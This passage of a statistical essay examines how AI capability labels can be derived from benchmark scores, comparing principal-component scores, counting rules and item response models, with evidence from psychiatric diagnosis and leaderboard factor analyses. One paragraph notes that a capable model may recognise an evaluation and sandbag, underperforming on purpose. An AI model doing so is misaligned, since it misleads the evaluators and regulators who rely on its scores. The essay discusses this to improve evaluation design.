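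The minimum scores could change a label in other cases. A model with 64% on MMLU-Pro and the scores of OpenAI's o1-mini on the other three benchmarks would have a PC1 of about 2.2, far above the threshold, but testing would stop at the first step. Each minimum is a cutoff on a single indicator and, like the cutoffs in a counting rule, does not account for how far a score is above or below it.

### Counting the same models

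The regulator could instead count how many thresholds a model passes. GPT-4o can still serve as the borderline case if its four scores become the four thresholds and a tie counts as a pass. The comparison below is a new calculation from the study's published table, not one of the study's results. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their data a proof of concept with many known failures, including a broken test run for DeepSeek-R1, and they filled in a few missing scores statistically. The data can illustrate how the rules behave but are not reliable enough to label these models.

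| Rule | Models that get the label, of 33 |
|---|---|
| At least GPT-4o's score on all 4 benchmarks | 5 |
| On at least 3 of 4 | 7 |
| On at least 2 of 4 | 11 |
| On at least 1 of 4 | 16 |
| At least GPT-4o's PC1 | 9 |

Nine models qualify on PC1, and no required number of benchmark passes selects exactly those nine. Seven of them pass three benchmarks. All nine pass at least two, but so do two other models.

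Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash (1.337) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B (1.108) are the two models that qualify on PC1 but fail the three-of-four rule. Both beat GPT-4o on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 but score below it on MMLU-Pro and HumanEval. Gemini 1.5 Flash leads by 14 points on MATH-level-5 and 10 on GPQA-diamond, which in PC1 more than offsets its deficits of 5 points on MMLU-Pro and 8 on HumanEval. The three-of-four rule doesn't take the size of these margins into account, so the model fails with two passes out of four.

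Relaxing the rule to two of four admits these models, but also GPT-4o mini, with a PC1 of 0.798, and Amazon's Nova Pro, with 0.739. Nova Pro gets its second pass by tying with GPT-4o on GPQA-diamond. Mistral Large has a higher PC1 than either, at 0.942, but is excluded because it passes only in mathematics. A regulator who wanted the same nine models from a counting rule would have to change the individual thresholds, because no choice of k selects them.

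The one-of-four rule produces the oddest result, because Meta's Llama 3 8B qualifies and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B does not. Llama 3 8B has a PC1 of −0.934, but it passes on MATH-level-5, where it got 47.7% and GPT-4o got 47.6%. Llama 3.1 405B has a PC1 of 0.523 but no passes, since it missed GPT-4o's score by 0.3 points on MMLU-Pro, by 2.4 points in mathematics, and by more on the other two. The count puts the weaker model above the stronger one because the first cut discards how far each score was above or below GPT-4o's.

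Despite these cases, the two-of-four and three-of-four rules each classify 31 of the 33 models the same way as PC1, and PC1 isn't necessarily right about the other two. If "high-impact" means strong in every area, the rule is meant to stop a lead in mathematics from making up for weaker programming, and Gemini 1.5 Flash should fail it. If it means a high general level, preventing this loses information without any benefit.

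### How much information a cut removes

Statisticians have a formula for how much information is lost, on average, when a score is reduced to two categories. It applies when an indicator X follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and has a correlation of r with an outcome Y that evaluators care about, such as success at a real task. X is replaced with B, which is 1 when X is above a threshold z and 0 otherwise, and p is the share of cases above the threshold.

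The covariance of X and B is the average of X × B, because X has a mean of 0. That average is the integral of xφ(x) from z upwards, where φ is the normal density, the height of the bell curve. The integral equals φ(z). The standard deviation of X is 1 and that of B is √(p(1−p)), so the correlation between the score and its yes-or-no version is:

φ(z) / √(p(1−p))

If Y depends linearly on X, and B adds no information about Y beyond what X provides, the correlation between B and Y is r multiplied by this factor. *Artificial Dichotomization*, an online chapter on correcting correlations after such cuts, gives the general formula. In the best-known case, from Cohen (1983), a cut at the mean reduces a correlation of r to 0.798r, so the yes-or-no variable accounts for only 0.637 times as much of the variance in Y as X does.

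| Share of cases above the threshold | Correlations shrink to this fraction | Variance accounted for shrinks to |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.798 | 0.637 |
| 25% | 0.734 | 0.539 |
| 10% | 0.585 | 0.342 |
| 5% | 0.473 | 0.224 |
| 1% | 0.268 | 0.072 |

A label that flags the top tenth of models therefore keeps a little under 59% of each correlation the underlying score had, and about a third of the variance the score explained. Rare labels lose the most because they leave nearly all the models in one group. If only one model in a hundred is labelled Critical, "not Critical" covers everything from the model just below the threshold to the weakest one tested.

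The formula measures how much information a cut loses when the outcome rises in a straight line with the score. Applying it to a risk label therefore assumes that danger rises steadily with capability. If danger were instead flat up to some level of capability and then jumped, a cut exactly at the jump would keep all of the score's information about danger, however rare the label.

A counting rule loses information twice, first when each score becomes a pass or fail and again when the number of passes becomes a label, but the two losses don't simply multiply. With four normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.59 between each pair (the average in the Joint Research Centre example), and every threshold set at the median, the number of passes has a correlation of 0.89 with the total of the original scores. A label for three or more passes has a correlation of 0.77 with that total. A single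 cut on the total that labels the same share of models, about 41%, does only slightly better, at 0.79.

When the tests agree with each other, most of the loss comes from using a label at all, and counting passes adds little to it. The gap is wider if the four scores are unrelated: the label for three or more passes has a correlation of 0.65 with the total, against 0.76 for a single cutoff on the total that labels the same share of systems. A developer whose indicators measure quite different skills therefore loses more information by counting passes, but also has the weakest reason to add the scores up.

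### The evidence from psychiatric diagnosis

Psychiatrists have used counting rules for decades and have the follow-up data that AI evaluators lack. In *Seven reasons why binary diagnostic categories should be replaced*, Lahey, Tiemeier and Krueger (2022) describe a study in which parents of 288 children rated nine symptoms of depression from 0 to 3, then rated them again one to two weeks later. The two totals agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers reduced each rating to symptom present or absent, the correlation fell to 0.74.

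When they then applied the full diagnostic rule, agreement on the diagnosis was 0.44 by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Only 34.6% of the children who met the criteria at the first rating still met them at the second. Lahey and colleagues point out that kappa and the intraclass correlation aren't directly comparable, so the drop from 0.74 to 0.44 is only a rough guide to the effect of the second cut. The percentage also seems to be based on only about 26 children, the group size that fits the published figures.

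Markon, Chmielewski and Miller (2011) found the same pattern in much larger samples. Their paper, *The reliability and validity of discrete and continuous measures of psychopathology*, reports two meta-analyses covering 58 studies and 59,575 participants. They estimated that replacing a category with a continuous measure raises reliability by 15% and validity by 37%. The gains appeared across all types of sample and all forms of psychopathology, with little evidence of exceptions. For effects of typical size, the gains would let researchers reach the same statistical power with almost half as many participants.

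These numbers are close to what the formula predicts. If validity is a correlation with some other measure, a gain of 37% means the category kept 0.73 of the original correlation, as expected from a cut that flags a quarter of people. The square of 0.73 is 0.53, which matches the near-halving of the samples. The studies will have used many different thresholds, so the match may be partly luck, but the result doesn't need an explanation specific to psychiatry.

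Combining indicators into a category can lose useful information even when each indicator has already been reduced to yes or no. In *DSM criteria for major depression*, Aggen, Neale and Kendler (2005) used yes-or-no data on nine diagnostic criteria, plus the duration of the episode, to compare the standard diagnosis with a scale from a statistical model that accounts for which criteria a person meets as well as how many. The scale was far better at predicting neuroticism, a personality trait, and future episodes of depression, and it gave more precise estimates of heritability. Both methods used the same yes-or-no data, so the scale's advantage can't have come from recovering detail lost when the criteria were reduced to yes or no.

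The scale had weaknesses too. Its criteria were unevenly spaced in severity, so it measured people poorly in some ranges. Aggen and colleagues also found that the criteria largely formed a single dimension, which justified putting everyone on one scale, but *The structure of the symptoms of major depression* reports that later analyses of depressive symptoms have often needed several dimensions. A single score can leave out something important even when it predicts better than a diagnosis.

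Counting passes treats them as interchangeable, an assumption that research on alcohol use disorder has tested. The DSM-5 lists 11 criteria and grades the disorder by how many a person meets: two or three is mild, four or five is moderate, and six or more is severe. Lane and Sher (2014), in *Limits of Current Approaches to Diagnosis Severity Based on Criterion Counts*, used survey data on 22,177 people who had drunk alcohol in the past year. They compared every combination of criteria that occurred with several other measures of severity.

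Severity varied substantially between combinations of criteria with the same count. The ranges for different counts also overlapped, so some people who met fewer criteria had worse problems than some who met more. Lane and Sher concluded that grades based on counts are "at best imprecise, and potentially misleading", and that other diagnoses built this way almost certainly have the same flaw.

In a later study, *Diagnostic Criteria for Identifying Individuals at High Risk of Progression*, Miller, Kuo and colleagues (2023) used data on 13,110 people to identify six criteria, including withdrawal and craving, that occur mostly in severe cases. They then followed a second group of adolescents and young adults, including 1,016 who had at some point had a mild or moderate disorder. Of the 317 who had met at least one of the six criteria, 33.4% developed a severe disorder, compared with 12.9% of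 the 699 who hadn't.

Part of this gap arises because people with a high-risk criterion usually met more criteria overall. After adjusting for the number of criteria met, Miller and colleagues still found about twice the risk of progression (hazard ratio 2.06). Their participants came from a study of families, many chosen for a history of alcohol dependence, so the exact percentages may not hold for the general population.

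The AI counterpart would be two models that each pass four of six cybersecurity tests. One can break into a company network, while the other's fourth pass is for solving security puzzles instead. Nobody has follow-up data on how much more harm the first model leads to, and developers are trying to prevent the most important outcome from ever happening. The size of the psychiatric effects therefore can't be applied to AI, but a count can hide a serious item among minor ones whatever the items are.

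### What speaks for a category anyway

Deciding whether a duty applies still requires a yes or no. Defenders of psychiatric diagnosis make the same point about treatment, which a doctor either gives or doesn't. Lahey and colleagues reply that this decision can be made without a binary diagnosis. They propose that people could seek help at any point on the scale where their distress outweighs the usually small risks of treatment. They concede that this judgement would be subjective, because there are no sound data on where the benefits of treatment begin to exceed its drawbacks.

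Their alternative depends on the patient, who feels the distress and wants the help. An AI developer is in nearly the opposite position, since the label brings it costs and delays while most of the benefit goes to other people. If the company could decide case by case at what score its duties begin, it would always have a reason to set that score just above its newest model's. A threshold fixed beforehand removes that choice, which seems a good enough reason to accept some loss of information.

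Simple rules are also harder to contest. A company that fails a count has to dispute a test result or a threshold, while one that fails on PC1 can also dispute which models were in the table, because the means, scale factors and weights all depend on them. Hobbhahn and colleagues found that the choice of models made little difference to the ranking, with Kendall's tau averaging 0.98 after they removed 20 of the 33 models at random. But a company could still contest its result if a different choice of models would shift the scores enough to move its own model into another category.

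However, this argument for simplicity supports a plain average about as well as a count. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend their equal-weight version to a regulator who wants the simplest reasonable method. It picks out the same nine models and needs no table of other models once the threshold is fixed, and anyone can check it with a calculator. The stronger reason to count is a belief that high scores elsewhere shouldn't make up for some weaknesses.

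Publishing a score instead of a label would still require someone to set a threshold. A regulator can't use Mistral Large's score of 0.942 to determine its maker's duties until someone decides the score at which they begin, which is 0.99 in the example. Without an official threshold, every customer, insurer and government would choose its own, and each of those choices would discard as much information as the official one.

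A developer can avoid reducing scores to a label before a decision requires it. Readers can work out the label from a model's full set of scores, which they could not recover from the label alone. The comparison between PC1 and counting was possible only because Hobbhahn and colleagues printed all four benchmark scores for every model. If they had printed only a list of nine names, no reader could have found out that Gemini 1.5 Flash was on it because of the choice of rule, or that Llama 3.1 405B had missed one threshold by 0.3 points.

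## How a latent-variable model can justify a label

Passing four cyber tests out of six does not by itself show that an AI model has a high level of cyber capability. To label the model High on that basis, a developer needs a reason to think that the tests reflect one attribute and that more passes mean more of it. A latent-variable model can provide that reason. It is a statistical hypothesis that an unobserved attribute, θ (theta), underlies all the scores, and unlike an average, it makes predictions that can be tested against the scores.

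### Two models of where scores come from

The one-factor model is for scores on a continuous scale, such as percentages:

X_j = μ_j + λ_jθ + ε_j

X_j is an AI model's score on indicator j, and μ_j is the average score on that indicator across all the AI models. θ is the AI model's level of the attribute, on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The loading λ_j is how many points the expected score rises when θ rises by one unit. The error ε_j covers everything else that affected the score. It averages zero and is unrelated to θ and to the errors on the other indicators.

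In the one-factor model, the indicators share nothing except θ, so the correlation between any two standardised indicators should equal the product of their loadings. With six indicators, the model has to reproduce 15 correlations from six loadings, so it can fit badly, unlike principal component analysis. Testing the model takes at least four indicators, because three loadings can usually match three correlations exactly.

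McNeish and Wolf (2020), in *Thinking twice about sum scores*, give an example of a one-factor model that fits badly. They used six short cognitive tests, three verbal and three of speed, from a 1939 dataset of 301 students. The best one-factor model gives the verbal tests loadings of 0.82, 0.85 and 0.79, but the speed tests only 0.17, 0.18 and 0.26. It therefore predicts a correlation of 0.17 × 0.18, or 0.03, between fast addition and fast dot counting. A model with separate verbal and speed factors gives those two tests loadings of 0.58 and 0.71, which imply a correlation of 0.41. The RMSEA, a common measure of misfit for which 0.06 or less counts as good, is 0.20 for the one-factor model and 0.05 for the two-factor model. A sum of all six scores would therefore mix two abilities.

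Passes and fails need a different equation, because a probability can't rise in a straight line beyond 1. The two-parameter item response model uses an S-shaped curve:

P(X_j = 1 | θ) = exp[a_j(θ − b_j)] / (1 + exp[a_j(θ − b_j)])

X_j is now 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the left-hand side is the probability of a pass at a given θ. The difficulty b_j is the level of θ at which that probability is one half. The discrimination a_j sets how steeply the probability rises with θ. Each extra unit of θ multiplies the odds of passing by exp(a_j). An AI model one unit above an indicator's difficulty passes 88% of the time if the discrimination is 2, but 62% of the time if it is 0.5. The Rasch model is the special case in which every indicator has the same discrimination, usually set to 1.

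### A label that needs three passes out of five

Suppose five indicators all have a discrimination of 2, with difficulties of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and an AI model gets the label if it passes at least three. At θ = 0, its chances of passing each indicator are, in order, 0.88, 0.73, 0.50, 0.27 and 0.12.

To find the probability of the label, add the indicators one at a time. Let p_j be the chance of passing indicator j, and let f_j(k) be the probability of exactly k passes on the first j indicators, starting from f_0(0) = 1. An AI model can reach k passes in two ways, by having k already and failing the new indicator or by having k − 1 and passing it:

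f_j(k) = f_{j−1}(k) × (1 − p_j) + f_{j−1}(k − 1) × p_j

For example, the chance of exactly one pass on the first two indicators is 0.881 × 0.269 + 0.119 × 0.731, or 0.324.

| Indicators so far, at θ = 0 | 0 passes | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 4 passes | 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.881 | | | | |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.324 | 0.644 | | | |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.178 | 0.484 | 0.322 | | |
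| 4 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.402 | 0.366 | 0.087 | |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.120 | 0.370 | 0.370 | 0.120 | 0.010 |

The last three entries in the bottom row add up to 0.50. Repeating the calculation at other levels of θ gives the following.

| θ | Probability of the label |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.03 |
| −0.5 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.97 |

So the rule "at least three of five" approximates a threshold at θ = 0. An AI model one unit below the threshold almost never gets the label, and a model one unit above it almost always does.

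### What the justification assumes

The step from "passed at least three" to "has a high level of the attribute" depends on five premises:

1. One attribute lies behind all the indicators.
2. As that attribute rises, passing each indicator becomes more likely, or at least no less likely.
3. Local independence holds, so that θ is the only thing connecting the results.
4. Each indicator relates to θ in the same way for all the AI models under comparison, which is measurement invariance.
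5. The required count or score corresponds to a level of θ that matters.

Tests can correlate without a common attribute behind them. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* (Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom, 2024) gives the example of depression, where insomnia can directly cause fatigue and poor concentration, so the symptoms form a network of causes. Cybersecurity test scores could be linked in a similar way, because an AI agent that can work for longer gets more attempts at breaking into a computer network. If so, a total score would be an index of the overall state, like a stock market index, and would need a different justification from a latent-variable model.

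Factor analysis can show that the indicators need more than one dimension, but it can't rule out a network, because some latent-variable model usually fits the same data equally well. An intervention would be more informative. If a developer trained an AI model on one skill alone, scores on the connected tests should rise under a network model, but under a common-attribute model they should rise only if the training had raised θ. In practice, developers would struggle to train only one skill.

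The premise that passing becomes more likely with ability is less safe for AI models than for people taking exams, because a more capable model may be better at recognising an evaluation and sandbagging. Stronger safety training can also make a capable model refuse a task that a weaker one attempts. To check an indicator, evaluators can group models by how many of the other indicators they pass, then see whether the pass rate on the indicator being checked falls as that number rises. This check won't catch a model that underperforms on everything, because that model will be placed in a low group.

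In a long test, it matters less if the curves of a few indicators fall as θ rises. Sijtsma and colleagues describe a result by the statistician William Stout that allows some individual curves to fall as long as the average curve keeps rising. Under that condition, people's percentile ranks on the total approach their ranks on θ as the number of items grows. Five indicators are far too few to rely on this result.

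Local independence means that the probability of any pattern of results, at a given θ, is the product of the separate probabilities. Every step of the recursion in the example depends on it. It fails if two tests share a harness, a file format or a piece of software that one AI model handles badly. The usual check is Q3, which de Ayala covers in the appendices to a textbook on item response theory. It subtracts each indicator's predicted result from its actual result and correlates the differences for each pair of indicators. A correlation well above zero suggests that the pair shares something besides θ. This affects the weights as well as the error rates. The fitting procedure can attribute the shared part to θ and give both tests a high discrimination, so two near-copies of one test can look like the best indicators in the set.

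Contamination is the most obvious threat to measurement invariance. Suppose one developer's training data included material from the third and fourth tests in the example, which lowered each test's difficulty by one unit for that developer's models. A model from that developer with θ = −0.5 would then have a 52% chance of getting the label instead of 17%, even though it was no more capable.

Psychometricians use differential item functioning analysis to check whether a test item works the same way for different groups. They compare people from different groups who have the same θ, or the same score on the other items, and check whether they pass the item equally often. For AI models, the groups could be developers or model families. The analysis detects an indicator that is unusually easy or hard for one group compared with the other indicators. But if one developer's training makes every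 indicator easier by the same amount, the results look exactly like those of a developer whose models are better. Only an outside comparison, such as newly written tests, can distinguish the two cases.

The statistics provide no evidence for the last premise. The zero on the θ scale is usually the average of the cases in the data, so adding some weak AI models to the sample would shift every difficulty without changing what any model can do. The five indicators place the threshold at θ = 0, but they do not show whether an AI model at that level could help anyone cause serious harm. Determining that requires evidence from outside the test, such as a study of what people achieve with AI models at different levels of θ.

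Once someone has chosen a meaningful level, converting it to a required number of passes is easier. *Classification and Measurement*, a short guide to classifying examinees, recommends taking one level just above the cut-point and one just below it, and calculating how likely the observed score is at each. The examinee passes if the ratio of the two likelihoods, upper to lower, is large enough, fails if it is small enough, and otherwise answers more questions. In the example, with levels of 0.5 and −0.5, three passes are 2.7 times as likely at the upper level as at the lower. The ratio is 20 for four passes and 148 for five. Three passes are therefore rather weak evidence that an AI model is above the threshold. A developer who wanted to be confident before assigning the label would require four, though a cautious one might act on three.

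### Why a cut on the count puts groups in the right order

The first three premises on the list are enough to justify a simple count as a way of ordering groups. Grayson (1988), in *Two-group classification in latent trait theory*, showed that, for pass/fail indicators, the number of passes has a "monotone likelihood ratio" in θ. If K is a higher count than C, the ratio

P(K passes | θ) / P(C passes | θ)

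never falls as θ rises. In the example, three passes are 0.14 times as likely as two at θ = −1, equally likely at θ = 0, and 7.4 times as likely at θ = 1.

The statisticians S. G. Ghurye and David Wallace had already proved a more general version in 1959, according to Ünlü (2007), in *A Note on Monotone Likelihood Ratio of the Total Score Variable*. Ünlü also corrects a mistake in a later proof and gives a short one. Let the odds of passing indicator j be p_j / (1 − p_j). Under local independence, the probability of exactly k passes is

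P(k passes | θ) = (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n) × S_k

where S_k is found by multiplying the odds within each possible set of k indicators and adding up the results. The product in front is the same for every k, so it cancels when one count is divided by another and leaves S_K / S_C. As θ rises, none of the odds fall. Ünlü shows by algebra that S_k / S_{k−1} then can't fall either, and multiplying these ratios together covers any two counts.

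What a developer needs is the reverse inference, from the count to θ. Hemker, Sijtsma and colleagues (1997), in *Stochastic ordering using the latent trait and the sum score*, spell out that it follows from the monotone ratio. For any level s,

P(θ > s | C passes) ≤ P(θ > s | K passes)

For any threshold on θ, the share of AI models above it is at least as large among those with three passes as among those with two, so the average θ is also at least as high. Hemker and colleagues note that decisions based on a cut-off for the total depend on this property. Grayson showed that the best rule based on the count for sorting cases into those above and below a chosen θ is a single cut-off.

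The theorem is attractive because it assumes little. The curves needn't be S-shaped, the discriminations can differ, and nobody has to estimate θ. But it does assume a single attribute. If there are several, an AI model that is at least as strong as another in all of them will still tend to pass more tests. Ünlü reports, however, that a higher count then no longer guarantees a better position, although simulations produced exceptions only with unrealistic values.

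### Indicators with more than two levels

An indicator might instead have several levels, such as 0 for no progress on a simulated attack, 1 for a first foothold, 2 for control of one machine and 3 for control of the network. In all the models that Hemker and colleagues examined, a higher total across such indicators still becomes more likely as θ rises. But a higher total no longer guarantees that θ is likely to be higher.

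One of their counterexamples uses two indicators, each with levels from 0 to 3, and assumes that θ has a normal distribution. Among cases with a total of 2, 53.6% are above θ = 0, compared with only 46.4% of those with a total of 3. The first indicator's three steps are almost equally difficult, so nearly every case scores either 0 or 3 on it, and a slight advantage is enough to move from 0 to 3. The second indicator's steps are far apart in difficulty. A total of 3 therefore usually means 3 on the first indicator and 0 on the second, while a total of 2 usually means 0 on the first and 2 on the second, which is harder to achieve.

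Among the models that Hemker and colleagues considered, only the partial credit model and its special cases guarantee the right order. In that model, the chance of reaching a level rather than the one just below it follows a Rasch curve, with the same discrimination for every step of every indicator. Hemker and colleagues stress that their counterexamples use extreme values and that the problem does not arise in many realistic cases, but they hold whoever uses the total responsible for checking.

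A developer who needs only one threshold can rely on a weaker result, which van der Ark and Bergsma (2010) proved in *A Note on Stochastic Ordering of the Latent Trait* for a broad class of models whose indicators have several levels. If systems with totals up to some value form a low group and the rest form a high group, the high group is stochastically higher on θ. This is enough to justify a High label when the only alternative is "not High". The result doesn't cover every scheme with a middle tier, because a middle tier leaves out both the lowest and the highest totals.

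For continuous scores, Sijtsma and colleagues cite a proof that the sum orders θ correctly under the one-factor model if everything is normally distributed. A developer can therefore defend an average of percentages much as they would a count of passes, if those stricter assumptions are reasonable.

### When fewer passes mean more ability

An ordering of groups by count doesn't settle whether each AI model has the right label. That depends on which indicators it passed, and the two-parameter model gives an exact answer. The logarithm of the probability of a pattern of passes and fails is

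Σ x_j a_j(θ − b_j) − Σ log(1 + exp[a_j(θ − b_j)])

where x_j is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The second sum is the same for every pattern. In the first, the only part that involves both the results and θ is θ × Σ a_j x_j. The results therefore affect the estimate of θ only through Σ a_j x_j, the count with each pass weighted by its discrimination.

If all the discriminations are equal, as in the Rasch model, the discrimination-weighted sum of passes is the plain count multiplied by a constant. The count is then "sufficient", meaning that it carries all the information the results contain about θ. In the example with five indicators of discrimination 2, an AI model that passes the three hardest tests has the same estimated θ as one that passes the three easiest, because its failures on the two easiest tests exactly offset its passes on the harder ones. If AI models often passed hard tests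 while failing easier ones, the sensible conclusion would be that the Rasch model was wrong.

If the difficulties stay the same but the discriminations change to 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2 and 2, the three easier tests become weak indicators and the two harder ones become strong. Each estimate below is the value of θ that makes that pattern most probable.

| Tests passed | Passes | Weighted count | Estimated θ | Label at three passes |
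|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three weak | 3 | 1.5 | −0.09 | yes |
| One strong | 1 | 2.0 | 0.25 | no |
| One weak, one strong | 2 | 2.5 | 0.52 | no |
| Two strong | 2 | 4.0 | 1.29 | no |

The only AI model in the table that gets the label has the lowest estimate. Even a single strong pass outranks three weak ones.

This doesn't contradict the ordering theorem. With the new discriminations, exactly three passes are 0.30 times as likely as two at θ = −1, 0.69 times as likely at θ = 0 and 1.9 times as likely at θ = 1, so the ratio still rises with θ. The group with three passes has a higher average θ because it also includes AI models that passed one or both strong tests. But because the theorem is about averages, a developer who cites it doesn't answer the complaint of a company whose model passed both strong tests and missed the label.

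The company shouldn't rely too heavily on its estimate of 1.29 either. With five indicators, the estimates of −0.09 and 1.29 each have a standard error of roughly 0.8 to 0.9, so the gap between them could easily be due to chance. Passing both strong tests and failing all three weak ones is also unusual. Even at θ = 1.29, where this pattern is most likely, only 1.3% of AI models would show it.

Reversals like this also occur when the model is fitted to real diagnostic criteria. Cooper and Balsis (2009), in *When Less Is More*, fitted two-parameter models to data from 41,227 people and estimated the severity of every combination of criteria for a disorder whose diagnosis requires four. Many combinations of three criteria, too few for a diagnosis, indicated greater severity than combinations of four.

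Lane and Sher found a similar overlap for alcohol use disorder using outside measures of severity, which makes the overlap harder to dismiss as a product of one statistical model. Cooper and Balsis estimated severity from their model, so the reversals they found are only as believable as the model's assumptions. They also scored every possible combination of symptoms, and most combinations are rare, so the share of patients with a reversed combination could be much smaller than the share of combinations that are reversed.

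### The dispute over simple sums

Psychologists disagree about how much this should worry anyone who adds up scores. McNeish and Wolf argue that a sum is itself a latent-variable model that requires all loadings to be equal and all error variances to be equal. When they fitted that model to the six cognitive tests, its estimates correlated perfectly with the sum. They conclude that researchers who use sums should have to justify them like any other model, and that evidence for a model with unequal loadings doesn't justify a sum. They point to the Beck Depression Inventory, a widely used questionnaire. Its main validation paper supported two factors with unequal loadings, but clinicians and researchers add up all 21 answers and apply cut-offs to the total.

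McNeish and Wolf's most striking example is of two students whose test scores both sum to 28. The one-factor model gives the first an estimated ability of 1.43, well above average, and the second −0.88, well below. But McNeish and Wolf later reject that model because the six tests measure two things. The first student did better on the verbal tests (15 against 6) and the second did better on the speed tests (22 against 13), a difference that neither the sum nor the single factor score shows. The example is a strong argument for checking whether the tests measure one attribute, but a weaker one for weighting the scores.

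Within each group of three tests, the sum nearly agrees with the weighted score, accounting for 99% of the variance in the weighted verbal score and 96% in the weighted speed score. McNeish and Wolf accept that sums can be defensible in such cases and for quick clinical screening. They add that even at 96%, people with the same sum differ by up to about half a standard deviation in their weighted scores, which could matter when a high-stakes decision depends on a cut-off.

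Sijtsma and colleagues defend the sum with the ordering theorem, which doesn't require equal loadings. They also question whether weighting works as well in practice as in theory, because the weights are estimated from a limited sample and the assumed curves may be wrong. In a simulation, they generated data from a two-parameter model and compared both the sum and a statistical estimate of θ with the true θ. In many conditions, the sum had the higher correlation with the true θ in most of the 100 datasets, and where the estimate had the higher correlation, the difference was always small. When the true curves didn't have the S-shape that the estimate assumed, the sum's correlation was often much higher.

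In his reply, *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, McNeish (2024) has no major disagreement with the substance of their case, but he is concerned that few researchers check the conditions that would justify a sum. He cites reviews that found evidence of validity for only 2% of 288 scales in health psychology, 21% of 177 uses of established scales in social psychology, and 2% of 124 scales that researchers had made up themselves. In their *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy*, Sijtsma and colleagues answer that different methods often give similar results, and that when they don't, the cause may be a poorly worked-out theory of the attribute.

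Sijtsma and colleagues disagree with McNeish and Wolf less than their papers' titles suggest. Both want evidence that the items belong together, and they differ mainly over how much is lost by ignoring the items' weights. For AI labels, Sijtsma and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument for now, because there are so few frontier models from which to estimate weights. Cooper and Balsis had data on 41,227 people, while the Joint Research Centre's example had 33 AI models. But Sijtsma and colleagues' simulation measures how well a sum score performs across everyone, and a label affects an individual developer, so McNeish and Wolf's concern about individual cases remains.

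A developer can reduce that problem without estimating precise weights by leaving clearly weak indicators out of the count. In the example with unequal discriminations, the probability of receiving the label under the rule "at least three of five" is 0.10 at θ = −1, 0.33 at θ = 0 and 0.77 at θ = 1. If the developer drops the three weak tests and requires a pass on at least one of the two strong ones, the probabilities are 0.06, 0.36 and 0.87. The shorter test produces fewer errors at both ends because passing the three weak tests is no longer enough to receive the label.

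## Do AI evaluation profiles fit a latent-variable model?

A latent-variable model can justify a label only if the scores satisfy its assumptions. Since 2023, researchers have tested some of those assumptions on AI models, mostly through factor analyses of public leaderboards. They consistently find that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but they disagree about why and about how much the remaining differences matter.

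### The common factor

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reviews the early studies. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between the tests and one general factor common to all of them. Ruan and colleagues (2024) reduced benchmark scores to a few principal components and used these to predict how models would do on other tasks.

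The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which is the amount of variance it accounts for when each benchmark contributes a variance of 1. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data of the same size would produce. Maimon and colleagues (2026) used Kaiser's rule and a target for the total variance explained, and kept eight factors for 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

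Zhu's own data come from a July 2026 leaderboard by Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on every model, and include much newer models. Zhu chose twelve benchmarks, including four "economic" ones that imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools. On these, 96 configurations have complete scores, each configuration being one model at one setting for how long it reasons. Every pair of benchmarks correlates positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first eigenvalue is 9.53 out of a possible 12, or 79% of the variance, compared with 69% in the Joint Research Centre's example. The second is 0.91, so both rules keep a single factor.

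### Size and release date

Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. The study uses the scores of 4,395 models on 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles in logic, language and common sense. The models come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. In a plain factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. Larger models scored higher on this factor, and the number of parameters accounted for 47% of its variation.

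Kearns then transformed the scores so that capability relates to them through an S-shaped curve, and let model size influence the capabilities directly. After both changes, the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory.

But a version with the transformed scores and no information about size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The transformation therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and the adjustment for size changed very little. Kearns also reports that the new model predicted held-out tasks better than principal components did, with an average squared error of 1.16 against 1.47. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one of the 19 tasks.

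In a simpler and more convincing check, Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicts, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. So model size explains some of the correlation, but most of it remains.

Developers rarely publish the size of frontier models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. Date accounts for about half of the variation in the first of three extracted factors. Adjusting for date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. However, the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no drop.

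Scores that all improve over time can share a common factor for that reason alone. Among children aged five to fifteen, reading, arithmetic and running speed would all correlate strongly, because older children are better at all three. The correlations would be much weaker among ten-year-olds alone. Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.79, and release date accounts for half the variance in each. Among models released on the same date, the correlation between the benchmarks is then (0.79 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.58.

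Whether to make this adjustment depends on the label. It is unnecessary for a regulator who wants to know if a model is highly capable, since it doesn't matter whether the model is better because it is newer or larger. But a developer who wants to infer a model's cyber ability from its general score should adjust, because they need to compare it with other current models, among which the two abilities are probably less strongly related.

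### What one factor leaves out

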